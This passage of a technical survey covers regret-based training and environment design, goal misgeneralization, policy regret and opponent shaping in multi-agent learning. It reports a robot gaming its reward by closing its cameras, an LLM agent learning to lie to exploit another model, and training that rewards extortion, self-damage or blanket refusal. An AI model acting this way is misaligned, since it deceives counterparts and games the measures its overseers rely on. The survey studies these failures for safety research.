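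If training reaches a Nash equilibrium in which the designer and the antagonist jointly best-respond to the protagonist, the protagonist has a minimax regret policy. The proof treats the designer and the antagonist as one player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist. However, training is not guaranteed to reach this equilibrium, and a weak antagonist makes regret look smaller than it is.

Dennis and colleagues tested their agents in mazes that people had designed to be difficult. PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and one called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against a return-minimizing designer solved them in 10% and 0% of trials. Agents trained on random levels (domain randomization) solved neither. In a simulation of a hopping robot, the return-minimizing designer could push on the robot's joints, and it drove the robot's reward to zero once the researchers stopped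 limiting how hard it could push.

PAIRED is now mainly of historical interest. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that trained designers tend to produce too little variety, and that methods which store and reuse levels usually do better. Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) generates random levels, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent only on those. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the stored levels.

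### How regret training could prevent goal misgeneralization

Suppose a mouse searches mazes for cheese, and in almost all of its training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. When the cheese is somewhere else, a mouse that has learned this will still find its way through the maze, but it will go to the corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

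*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses this example to argue that regret is a safer training objective than average return. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, which leads to the same behavior as the true goal in most of training. The two goals can lead to different behavior in what the paper calls distinguishing levels. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true-goal return more than C below the best possible.

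Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing with C = 0.8, and that all other levels reward both goals alike. Suppose also that training may stop at any policy whose average return is within 0.02 of the best. A mouse that always heads for the corner does as well as possible in 99% of its training levels. It loses at most 1 in each of the others, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best and training may stop there. In deployment, the same mouse can lose more than 0.8 in 90% of levels, so its average return can be more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 below the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy like this exists whenever the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the tolerance.

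Suppose training stops only at a policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.02 of the lowest possible. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. The trained policy's return is therefore at most 0.02 below the best in each level, and also on average over any mixture of those levels in deployment. Training would not stop at the corner-seeking mouse, because its regret is above 0.8 in some levels.

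A tolerance of 0.02 is much harder to meet in every level than on average. A policy that is nearly optimal in every level will do well in any mixture of them, but the theorem about regret does not show that training can find such a policy. Similarly, the theorem about average return shows that a corner-seeking policy can pass, without showing that training will produce one. The practical argument for regret is that a designer looking for high regret will keep moving the cheese until the mouse follows it. The designer does not have to find the highest available regret. If it always comes within 0.05 of that, the guarantee weakens from 0.02 to 0.07.

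The guarantee covers only the levels the designer can choose from. Developers must be able to train the agent in the distinguishing levels, but they don't need to know which levels those are or what the proxy goal is. The agent must also be able to observe the level fully, and the reward must be correct even in rare levels.

### Grid-world experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three environments on a 13-by-13 grid. The first was the cheese-and-corner maze. In the second, the cheese usually shared a square with a dish during training, and going to the dish was the proxy goal. In the third, the mouse earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, so it made sense to collect every key. The test levels had ten keys and three chests, so collecting them all wasted time.

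The experiments compared domain randomization with PLR and ACCEL, and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%. For the best possible return in a level, the regret-based methods used either a practical estimate, the highest return seen so far in that level, or the exact value, which a path-finding algorithm can compute in mazes this small.

With domain randomization, the agents pursued the proxy goal in the corner and chest environments until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish environment, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Regret-based training usually needed fewer distinguishing levels, and in the corner environment every regret-based method worked at 1%. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. The agents that failed still solved ordinary levels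 and were good at reaching the corner or the dish.

Regret-based runs took about twice as long as domain randomization for the same number of training steps, but training domain randomization for longer did not close the gap. In the dish environment, when distinguishing levels were very rare, most regret-based methods did better after 200 million steps than domain randomization did after 1.5 billion. The gap depended partly on the setup. The researchers gave the agent six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's to make the dish more tempting. With one copy of each, even domain randomization was fairly robust.

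The regret-based methods also failed in several cases:

- Most of them stopped working when distinguishing levels became too rare. PLR cannot replay a level that it has never generated. ACCEL worked without any distinguishing levels in the original training set only when its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese.
- In the chest environment, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. The mouse rarely earned a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate missed much of the regret there.
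- Even some of the better corner agents had blind spots, where they failed to reach the cheese in a few positions.

The experiments also included designers that minimized the agent's return. In most runs in the corner environment, about 80% of the levels these designers stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary random levels. The resulting agents did badly even with the cheese in its usual place.

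These agents learned their task in a single stage of training, but language models go through several. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors, most of them in two stages with a different goal in each. They then had the agents choose between two objects. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that the new goal did not share. Brown and Young did not test regret-based training, but their result suggests that introducing distinguishing levels late may not fully remove a goal the agent has already learned.

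### Estimating regret

All the practical methods depend on an estimate of the best possible return, and the usual estimates are least accurate in the hardest levels. The highest return so far is a good estimate only if the agent has done well in the level at least once. Another common estimate, positive value loss, gives a high score to levels where the agent does better than predicted, but Mead and colleagues point out that the agent is more likely to do worse than predicted in a challenging level.

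Their alternative looks for moments in an attempt when the agent's prospects were better than at the start. Let V(s) be the return the agent can expect from situation s onward. In an environment without randomness, and leaving out the discount on later rewards:

Regret ≥ max over t of [rewards before step t + V(s_t)] − V(s₀)

Suppose the agent's expected return is 0.2 at the start, but before earning any reward it happens to reach a position from which its expected return is 0.7. A better policy could have gone there deliberately, so the regret is at least 0.5. In practice, V is a learned estimate of expected return and may be too high, so the bound can fail.

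Mead and colleagues tested this estimate in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the way to the goal and the agent has to find a key first. Random generation rarely produces mazes that require the key. PLR did extremely poorly with the older estimates and much better with the new one. A trained designer, which builds the maze as the agent explores it, did better still, and its lead grew in larger mazes, but it took about four times as long to train.

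To keep impossible levels out of training, the new method gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. This could also exclude the levels that matter for goal misgeneralization. A mouse that always runs to the corner never reaches cheese placed elsewhere, so every level with cheese elsewhere would score zero. The highest-return estimate has the same weakness, because it can show that the mouse could have done better only after the mouse has reached the cheese by accident at least once. Mead and colleagues did not test for goal misgeneralization.

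Other papers also criticize how these methods use regret. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PAIRED's approximation as bad, and notes that training a new optimal policy for each level instead takes a lot of computation. *PACE* (2026) objects that regret measures how much an agent could learn in theory, and so tends to select levels that are too hard for it now. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) replaces regret with learnability, which is p(1 − p) for an agent that solves the level with probability p. This score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. It is zero when the agent always fails, so it would also pass over the levels in which a mouse always goes to the wrong place.

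### Regret stagnation

Even with perfect estimates, minimax regret can stop an agent from learning things it could easily learn. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call this regret stagnation in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. It happens when the agent can't tell certain levels apart and no policy is best in all of them.

One example mixes ordinary mazes with T-mazes, where the agent must turn left or right without knowing where the goal is. It gets a reward of 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. An agent that turns left with probability q has a regret of 2(1 − q) if the goal is on the left and 2q if it is on the right. Tossing a coin minimizes its worst-case regret, giving a regret of 1 in both cases. In an ordinary maze, the reward is 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so regret is at most 0.9. An agent that tosses a coin in T-mazes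 and fails every ordinary maze therefore has the same worst-case regret as one that solves every ordinary maze. Once the agent has learned to toss the coin, the designer shows it only T-mazes, and it stops improving.

Beukman and colleagues propose minimizing regret in stages. The first stage finds an ordinary minimax regret policy and fixes the agent's behavior in every situation that can arise in the levels with the highest regret. The next stage minimizes the largest regret over the remaining levels, changing only the behavior that isn't yet fixed. This repeats until all the levels are covered. Beukman and colleagues prove that the final policy is still a minimax regret policy, and that no stage increases the largest regret among the levels still to be covered.

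One test of ReMiDi, an algorithm based on this idea, used a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. The agent can see which lever is correct in some levels but not in others, where the stakes are ten times as high. Random guessing in the hidden levels has a regret of about 19.7, while even the worst choice in the visible levels has a regret of only 2. So PLR trained almost entirely on the hidden levels, and its agent failed even when it could see the answer. ReMiDi's agent guessed equally well in the hidden levels and was always right in the visible ones. In a simulated walking task with a similar problem, a four-legged robot scored 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with PLR.

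Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to cause stagnation, which they say has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. ReMiDi also requires information about which situations can arise in each level, and this may be impractical outside small environments.

Stagnation also weakens the guarantee against goal misgeneralization. When the agent cannot fully observe its level, Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to their bound equal to the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest regret achievable in deployment. If training includes the T-mazes and deployment consists of ordinary solvable mazes, this term is 1. With a tolerance of 0.02, the bound allows the agent to fall 1.02 short of the best possible return, which is only 0.9 in those mazes, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

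### Wrong rewards in rare levels

Finding the levels where two goals call for different behavior helps only if pursuing the right one earns more reward there. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats a well-known example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess, and so closes its cameras. Suppose this trick works only in a few unusual rooms. A robot that really cleans has high regret in those rooms, because it earns less than it could by closing its cameras. A regret-maximizing designer would therefore train the robot there until it learned the trick. Training in randomly chosen rooms might have left the flaw undiscovered. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such corner cases and leave the problem to future work.

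One response is to train against many possible rewards. The method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses every reward function that is sufficiently correlated with the true one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies minimax regret to the problem. In this kind of training, a language model learns from a second model's predictions of how people would rate its answers. If r̂ is the list of predicted scores for the possible answers and Δ the list of errors in them, the objective is:

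min over π of max over Δ of Regret(π, r̂ + Δ), where the sizes of the errors add up to at most δ

The most damaging error raises the score of a single answer, the one with the largest r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ, where r̂ᵢ is the answer's predicted score and πᵢ is the probability of giving it. Suppose two answers have predicted scores of 1 and 0.9, and δ is 0.5. If the model always gives the first answer, the second might really score 1.4, so the worst-case regret is 0.4. Giving the first answer 60% of the time lowers the worst-case regret to 0.24, the lowest possible value. This protection depends on δ being large enough to cover the real errors.

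### Falling short and doing harm

Low regret also does not guarantee that an agent is harmless. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that comparing an agent with the best possible one cannot separate disappointing results from damaging ones. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 and an agent has a regret of 0.3. If the best possible result was 1, the agent achieved 0.7 and did good. If the best possible result was 0.1, the agent achieved −0.2, and people would have been better off without it.

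Marklund and colleagues propose two other benchmarks. The baseline value is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and they count any result below it as harmful. The orthogonal value is that of a course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a world in an arbitrary state without the improvements people have made. They judge how catastrophic a result is by how far it falls from the baseline value toward the orthogonal value. This is a definition and not yet a training method, and minimax regret training would still need a way to tell harm from a missed opportunity.

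The guarantees for minimax regret also assume the level is fixed before the agent acts, so they do not cover agents that influence their own benchmark. They do not account for how other people or programs might change their behavior once they learn the agent's policy.

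## The case for counting how others respond

When other players adapt to an agent, its behavior affects both its immediate payoff and what they do next. A third view of best-response training is that the score should account for their responses, so that an agent scores well only if it still does well after the others have adjusted.

The tit-for-tat example shows why this matters. Liu and colleagues use these payoffs for each round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the row player's first:

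| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| Defect | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Over 100 rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 60 points each. Defecting every time against the same cooperative moves would have earned 100 points, so each player has an external regret of 40.

But nobody could score 100 points against tit-for-tat. A player who always defects gets 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the other 99, for a total of 20.8. Defecting once and then cooperating again also lowers the player's total, because the player gains 0.4 in that round and loses 0.6 in the next, when the opponent retaliates. Liu and colleagues show that the only deviation that raises the total is to defect in the last round, which adds 0.4.

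Minimizing external regret leads players away from this outcome. Defecting earns more than cooperating against either move, so a player can keep its average external regret near zero only by defecting in almost every round. Two players who do this each earn about 0.2 a round.

### Learning to cooperate with an adaptive opponent

An early algorithm that avoids this problem comes from De Farias and Megiddo (2003), in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*. The agent chooses among several complete strategies, called experts, such as "always defect" and "always cooperate". Many regret-minimizing algorithms judge each expert by what its move would have earned against the opponent's actual move. The new algorithm judges an expert only by what the agent earned while following it, and follows it long enough to see how the opponent reacts. It works in phases:

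1. In phase i, the agent picks an expert at random with probability 1/i. Otherwise it picks the expert with the highest average payoff so far.
2. It follows that expert for N rounds, where N is the number of times it has now picked that expert.
3. It updates the expert's average payoff over all the rounds in which it followed that expert, and starts the next phase.

Always defecting against tit-for-tat averages at most 0.28 per round over a ten-round phase, because only the first round can yield 1. Always cooperating averages at least 0.54, even if the opponent starts the phase by retaliating for an earlier defection. Defection can look better in phases of three rounds or fewer, so the phases have to get longer.

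De Farias and Megiddo prove that, whatever the opponent does, the agent's long-run average payoff is at least as high as the average any expert earned while the agent was following it. So if one expert plays the strategy with the best worst-case payoff, the agent gets at least that payoff in the long run.

A stronger result compares the agent's payoff with what it would have earned by following the best expert from the start. This requires a "flexible" opponent, against whom the average payoff from following an expert settles at a value that doesn't depend on what happened earlier. Tit-for-tat is flexible toward these two experts because it returns to cooperating once the other player cooperates. Grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection, is not flexible. The agent will try defecting sooner or later, and it can never restore cooperation afterward.

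### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, defined a form of regret that takes the opponent's reactions into account. Write uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for the agent's payoff in round t, which can depend on all its actions so far because the opponent may have reacted to them. Leaving aside averages over random choices, external regret is:

R(T) = max over a of Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

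Policy regret is:

P(T) = max over a of Σₜ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

The two measures differ only in the first sum. For external regret, it is computed as if the agent played a in round t, with the opponent having reacted to the agent's actual earlier actions. For policy regret, it is computed as if the agent had played a from the first round and the opponent had reacted to that. The measures are equal if the opponent ignores the agent's past actions.

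In the 100-round match between two tit-for-tat players, always cooperating would have earned 60 and always defecting would have earned 20.8. Each player earned 60, so its policy regret is 0, while its external regret is 40.

This benchmark includes only strategies that repeat one action, so an agent with no policy regret may still have missed a better way to influence its opponent. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the agent with strategies that can react to earlier moves. They tested a simplified version of their measure in Stag Hunt, a game where each player receives 1 in one equilibrium and 0.5 in another. They report that minimizing this simplified measure can lead players to the better equilibrium.

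In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora and colleagues prove that external and policy regret can conflict, but that neither player has policy regret if both use algorithms that have no external regret and change little in response to the last few moves. Liu and colleagues object that this condition restricts how far opponents can adapt. The two measures agree here largely because a brief change in one player's behavior has little effect on the other.

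*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) applies the same criticism to AI development in general. Developers train and test most systems on fixed datasets and benchmarks, which don't respond to what the systems do. After release, people, institutions and other programs adapt to them. In the paper's hypothetical example, competing AI booking agents make phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables while many customers can't get one, even though each agent does what its developers asked.

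This is a position paper and its restaurant example is invented, but it cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to charge above competitive prices without communicating. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that improving each agent's score is not enough, because good results depend on which of several possible equilibria the whole group reaches, and no single agent's training can determine that.

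### The value of commitment

An agent can also gain from others' responses by committing to a strategy before they choose. In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm used the following game, which is the earlier game of U and D with one point added to each of the first player's payoffs. The leader chooses a row, the follower chooses a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
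|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

As in that game, the only equilibrium is Up and Left, which gives the leader 2. Committing to Down gives the leader 3, because the follower then prefers Right.

The leader does better still by committing to a mixture. If it plays Up with probability p, the follower expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, and so plays Right as long as p is below one half. The leader's expected payoff is then:

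4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p

The leader's payoff rises with p, the probability of playing Up, until p reaches one half, where the follower is indifferent. The leader then gets 3.5 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favor, but only 1.5 if the follower plays Left. A leader who doesn't want to depend on how the follower breaks the tie can play Up 49% of the time and get 3.49.

| Leader's commitment | Follower's response | Leader's payoff | Leader's external regret |
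|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Down | Right | 3 | 1 |
| Even mix | Right | 3.5 | 0.5 |

As before, Up does better than Down on external regret but worse on response payoff. Policy regret ranks them the same way as response payoff. Always playing Down earns 3 a round and always playing Up earns 2, so policy regret is 0 for Down and 1 a round for Up.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) point out in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* that the connection between policy regret and commitment is general. If the opponent always best-responds to the agent's current strategy, the benchmark in policy regret is the payoff a leader would get from the best strategy it could commit to, so minimizing policy regret means learning which strategy to commit to.

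*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) proves that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy gets at least as much as it would in the equilibria of the simultaneous-move game. The leader can always commit to its own equilibrium strategy, to which the follower's equilibrium strategy is a best response.

The follower has no such guarantee. In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, it gets 1 at equilibrium and 1 when the leader commits to Down, but only 0.5 against the even mix. Switching from Down to the even mix gains the leader half a point at the follower's expense. Training on response payoff can therefore teach an agent to take from others as well as to cooperate with them, and in repeated games it can reward extortion.

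### Opponent shaping

Two agents that are still learning have no fixed strategies to commit to, but each can influence what the other learns. Opponent shaping methods train an agent to use this influence.

Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for reactions within a match, because they affect the agent's rewards. But it treats the other agent's policy as fixed, so it ignores how the agent's behavior will change that policy in later training. If two agents start out cooperating and rarely retaliate, each learns to defect because defecting earns more reward, without accounting for how its own defections will teach the other to defect.

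LOLA, which stands for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, was an early solution by Jakob Foerster and colleagues. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA adjusts it to increase:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇V₂)

Here η∇V₂ is the other agent's next learning step, a small change to θ₂ in the direction that raises V₂ fastest. This step depends on how the first agent behaves, so the first agent can learn to behave in ways that make the step useful to itself.

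LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that the computation LOLA requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

They use a cheaper method, Advantage Alignment, which Juan Duque and colleagues developed. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average behavior in the same situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the first agent's advantage in round t, A₁(t), with:

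A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × Σ over k < t of γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)

A₂(t) is the other agent's advantage in that round, β sets the strength of the effect, and γ is a number below 1 that gives older rounds less weight. If recent rounds have gone well for the first agent, the sum is positive, and training favors actions that help the other agent. If they have gone badly, training favors actions that hurt the other agent.

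For example, let β be 1 and γ be 0.9, and consider only one previous round. In the current round, cooperating has an advantage of −0.1 for the first agent and 0.5 for the other, while defecting has advantages of 0.1 and −0.5. If the first agent's advantage in the previous round was 0.5, the extra term adds about 0.2 to cooperating and subtracts the same from defecting. The totals are then about 0.1 for cooperating and −0.1 for defecting, so training reinforces cooperation. If that advantage was −0.5, the extra term changes sign and training reinforces defection, so the agent learns something like tit-for-tat.

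### Language models in social dilemmas

Piche and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three games of ten rounds each. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. They labeled the actions A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognize the game.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each player requests a number of each item, and if their combined requests for an item exceed the supply, they split it in proportion to what they requested. Suppose there are ten hats and ten books. Each hat is worth 10 points to Alice and 1 to Bob, and each book is worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob. If both ask for everything, they split both items evenly and get 55 points each. If each asks only for the item they value more, they get 100 each.

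Trust-and-Split, the third game, adds communication. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values the coins more. Each player sends the other one message before asking for coins.

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced greedy agents in all three games, across models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started with a higher payoff than mutual defection gives, then drifted toward defection. In Split No-Comm, the models learned to ask for as much as possible of every item, including those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they honestly told each other which hand they had, then asked for all the coins.

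In Trust-and-Split, agents rewarded during training for the sum of both players' payoffs earned the maximum when they played each other, but greedy agents could easily exploit them.

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and defended themselves against greedy opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma they learned tit-for-tat, so they lost only the first round to an opponent who always defected. In Split No-Comm they earned about 86% of the reward for full cooperation. In six of eight training runs on Trust-and-Split, they learned to leave the coins to whoever valued them more.

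Piche and colleagues then trained new agents against fixed opponents, which tests what a policy earns after someone else has adapted to it. One agent, based on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. After about 150 training steps, it began to exploit GPT-5 nano, sometimes by lying about which hand beats which. They did only one run because of the cost. When new agents trained against six Advantage Alignment agents instead, they learned to cooperate. This also shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce cooperation when the other player already reciprocates.

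The test included only the six agents that had learned to cooperate best and left out the two less successful runs. The attackers may also have missed weaknesses that a better search would find. In Split No-Comm, the trained agents learned something close to grim trigger, so a single greedy request could end cooperation for the rest of the game. An agent that has to experiment to learn how its opponent reacts would do badly against them.

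### What makes responses hard to learn

Advantage Alignment uses the other agent's advantages during training, so the developer must know both agents' rewards. The trained agent can play without this information. Opponent shaping also depends on assumptions about how others learn. Liu and colleagues note that most of these methods have no theoretical guarantees, and that one method with a proof of convergence assumes the opponents are simple learners that don't shape others.

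Policy regret does not require a model of the opponent's learning, but no algorithm can keep it low against every opponent. Arora and colleagues proved this in a 2012 paper. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose its first action, A or B. If it chooses A, the opponent makes every later round worth 0, and if it chooses B, every later round is worth 1, whatever the agent does afterwards. The agent's expected score is half a point a round, while always playing B would have scored 1, so its policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Its external regret is zero, because both actions give the same score within each round.

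Learning is possible if the payoffs depend only on the agent's last few actions. The 2012 paper's method repeats each action for a block of rounds and gives an ordinary learning algorithm only the average payoff for the block. If payoffs depend on the current action and the previous m, after the first m rounds of a block the agent earns what it would have earned by playing that action all along. Longer blocks give more accurate averages but leave fewer chances to change actions. With the best block length, policy regret over T rounds grows as T^(2/3), compared with √T for external regret. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 points instead of 1,000.

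An opponent with a short memory doesn't always meet this condition. Liu and colleagues describe an opponent that chooses its second move based on the agent's first, then repeats its own previous move every round. It never needs to remember more than one round, but the agent's first move determines whether the agent faces cooperation or defection for the rest of the match. They prove that low regret by their measure requires opponents with imperfect memory, and their algorithms assume that the influence of early moves fades.

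Games with changing situations are even harder, because the agent has far more strategies to try. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that policy regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes until the agent has played about as many episodes as it has policies, even against an opponent with a short memory and a fixed way of responding. With two actions, ten situations and ten steps in each episode, there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10³⁰.

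The agent can learn much faster if similar policies lead to similar responses, because it can then generalize from the policies it has tried. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) proves that policy regret then grows only as √T, even if the agent sees only part of the situation, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate. The proof also requires the opponent's memory to be limited and the agent's observations to be informative enough.

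An exact best-responder does not satisfy this smoothness condition. In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, the follower switches from Right to Left once the leader plays Up more than half the time, and the leader's payoff drops from about 3.5 to about 1.5. The best commitment is at that threshold, so a small error in estimating the follower's preferences can cause this drop.

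## Can an agent raise its score by damaging its own situation?

An agent's regret falls when the agent does better or when the best possible result gets worse. An agent that can change its surroundings might therefore lower its regret by damaging its own prospects. Whether this works depends on the point from which the developer calculates the best possible result.

Suppose an agent can enter room X, where the best possible result is 10 and the agent would get 7. It could instead destroy the way to room X and enter room Y, where the best possible result is 2 and the agent would get 2.

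| | Enter room X | Destroy the way to X, enter room Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's result | 7 | 2 |
| Best possible result from the start | 10 | 10 |
| Regret measured from the start | 3 | 8 |
| Best possible result from the room reached | 10 | 2 |
| Regret measured from the room reached | 3 | 0 |

The agent loses 5 points in either case if it destroys the way to X. If the developer measures regret from the start, the agent's regret rises by the same 5 points. If the developer measures it from the room the agent ends up in, regret drops to zero, and training would favor the destruction.

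PAIRED and related methods measure regret from the start of a level. In PAIRED, the antagonist also makes separate attempts, so damage done by the protagonist can't lower the antagonist's return. External regret is more vulnerable because its benchmark in each round takes the agent's earlier actions, including any damage, as given.

A standard definition of optimal learning has the same weakness, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). An agent is asymptotically optimal if this shortfall shrinks to zero over time in every environment that a computer could simulate:

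V\*(h) − V^π(h)

Here h is the history so far, V\*(h) is the highest expected reward any agent could get from then on, and V^π(h) is the expected reward this agent will get. An agent in a trap therefore counts as optimal once it does as well as any agent could inside the trap.

Cohen and colleagues prove that agents meeting the stricter form of this definition end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning unable to reach any situation in which they could be destroyed. The proof assumes that no course of action yields almost the maximum reward forever. To be optimal in every possible environment, an agent has to keep trying everything, including whatever would destroy it. These agents fall into traps while exploring, which the definition neither rewards nor penalizes. Many theorists avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can always get from any state to any other.

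### Exploitability after the damage

In a zero-sum game, exploitability also depends on the point from which it is measured. Suppose a poker player gives all ten of its chips to its opponent in the first hand. Over the whole match, the opponent gains ten chips more than it would at equilibrium. If a developer measures exploitability only in the game that remains, the score is 0, because the player has no chips left to lose.

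In a general-sum game, an agent can improve its score by damaging its own situation even when the developer measures exploitability from the start of the game. Suppose two players would split a pot of 10 equally at equilibrium, but one of them can destroy the pot, leaving its opponent with 0 instead of 5. If exploitability means the opponent's gain over equilibrium, lower is better, and destroying the pot scores −5 while splitting it equally scores 0. A language model that refuses every request could look robust to attack for the same reason.

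NashConv does count this loss. The player who burns the pot could gain 5 by keeping it, so NashConv is 5 if the player burns the pot and 0 if the player keeps it.

### A game in which low regret requires a low payoff

To prove that external and policy regret can conflict, Arora and colleagues construct a game in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*. The agent chooses 1 or 0 in each round, and its payoff depends on its current action and its previous two:

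- If the previous two actions were both 1, playing 1 again earns 1/2 and switching to 0 earns 1.
- Otherwise the agent earns nothing, whatever it plays.

An agent that always plays 1 earns about 50 points over 100 rounds. It could have earned 1 instead of 1/2 in almost every round by switching to 0, so its external regret is also about 50. But no player could earn the benchmark's 100 points, because a player who switches once earns nothing in the next two rounds.

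An agent that alternates between 1 and 0 never plays 1 twice in a row, so it earns nothing. No other action would have earned anything in any of those rounds either, so the agent's external regret is 0.

| Pattern over 100 rounds | Payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | about 50 | about 50 | 0 |
| Alternate between 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | about 50 |
| Repeat 1, 1, 0 | about 33 | 0 | about 17 |

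In this game, any sequence of play with low external regret has high policy regret, and any sequence with low policy regret has high external regret. The proof also includes the claim that a sequence with low external regret earns almost nothing. This is too strong, since repeating 1, 1, 0 earns a third of a point per round. The theorem still holds because that pattern earns less than always playing 1.

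Regret matching, the learning rule behind the poker solvers, ends up earning nothing here. It chooses at random until it has played 1 three times in a row. The third 1 earns 1/2 when 0 would have earned 1, so the running total of regret for 0 becomes positive. The total for 1 is never positive, so the rule plays 0 from then on. It earns one more point and then nothing, while its average external regret shrinks toward zero. The damage is a side effect of comparing the two actions in each round without counting their effects on later rounds.

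Arora and colleagues answer that such conflicts may not arise in practice, because an opponent usually pursues its own interests instead of trying to give the agent high regret. The conflict disappears when both players use no-regret algorithms that react little to the other's last m moves. Leaving aside the average over random choices, player 1's policy regret over T rounds then satisfies:

P₁(T) ≤ ‖U₁‖ S(T) + R₁(T)

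R₁(T) is player 1's external regret, ‖U₁‖ measures the size of the entries in its payoff table, and S(T) limits the total change in the players' probabilities over all rounds. For multiplicative weights, a common learning rule that gradually shifts probability toward actions that have done well, S(T) is m√T. In a match of a million rounds, changing ten of one player's moves shifts the other's probabilities by at most 0.01 in total. In the game of 1s and 0s, a single change of action can eliminate the payoff for two rounds.

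This answer covers only short-lived reactions. In the theorem, policy regret compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had changed only its last m moves. If the agent's earlier behavior permanently changed how its opponent plays, the benchmark includes that damage. The theorem also needs m to be small compared with √T, so in a match of a million rounds it isn't useful for reactions that last 1,000 rounds or more.

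### Models that are optimal for the data they produce

Predictions can also change the outcomes used to judge them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a customer a high interest rate because its model predicts that the customer is likely to default. The high rate makes default more likely, and the bank's data then seem to confirm the prediction.

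Let D(θ) be the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. The model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average error on D(θ), which means it has no regret as long as the data stay the same. It is performatively optimal if its average error on D(θ) is no higher than the average error any other model, with parameters θ′, would have on D(θ′). An optimal model is the best commitment for a leader whose followers are the people the model makes predictions about.

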